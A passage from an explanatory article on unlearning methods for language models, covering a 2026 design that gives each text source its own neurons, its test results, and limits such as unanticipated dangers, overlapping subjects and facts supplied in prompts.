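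*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related design that does not mask gradients. It gives each source of text its own combination of neurons from a common pool. In the paper's Wikipedia model, every article activates 500 shared neurons per layer and 100 of another 8,000. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons, because few other articles change them, while the shared neurons learn what many articles have in common.

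Replacing an article's neurons with those of the most similar article made the model lose facts unique to the original but keep facts that other articles also contained. This closely matched the result of retraining without the article. After the Harry Potter books were removed from another model, it relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps. Leakage into the shared neurons increased slightly when articles' combinations of neurons overlapped more.

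This design isolates a source rather than a concept, though. An engineer who removed one article on diabetes would leave the model with everything it had learned about diabetes from other articles. To remove medicine, the engineer would have to define all medical text as one source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues haven't solved the problem of removal requests that don't match a predefined source.

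### Labels, neighbours and prompts

All these methods need someone to choose the concept in advance and label at least some of its text, so they can't isolate a danger that nobody anticipated. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but the tests with missing labels mostly withheld them at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of text, such as medical advice in online forums. The Wikipedia experiment included natural errors like this but didn't measure them, and Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question.

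The subjects may also overlap too much to separate. Virology depends on general biology, so deleting virology may damage the model's general biology, or leave enough of it to reconstruct much of the virology. Most of the evidence comes from loss on text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can still complete a dangerous task. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

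Deletion also can't stop a user from supplying the missing facts in the prompt. Filtered models can use dangerous information provided this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their own models. If the engineer removed every stored fact about a drug, a user could still paste in its leaflet and ask the model to calculate a dose.
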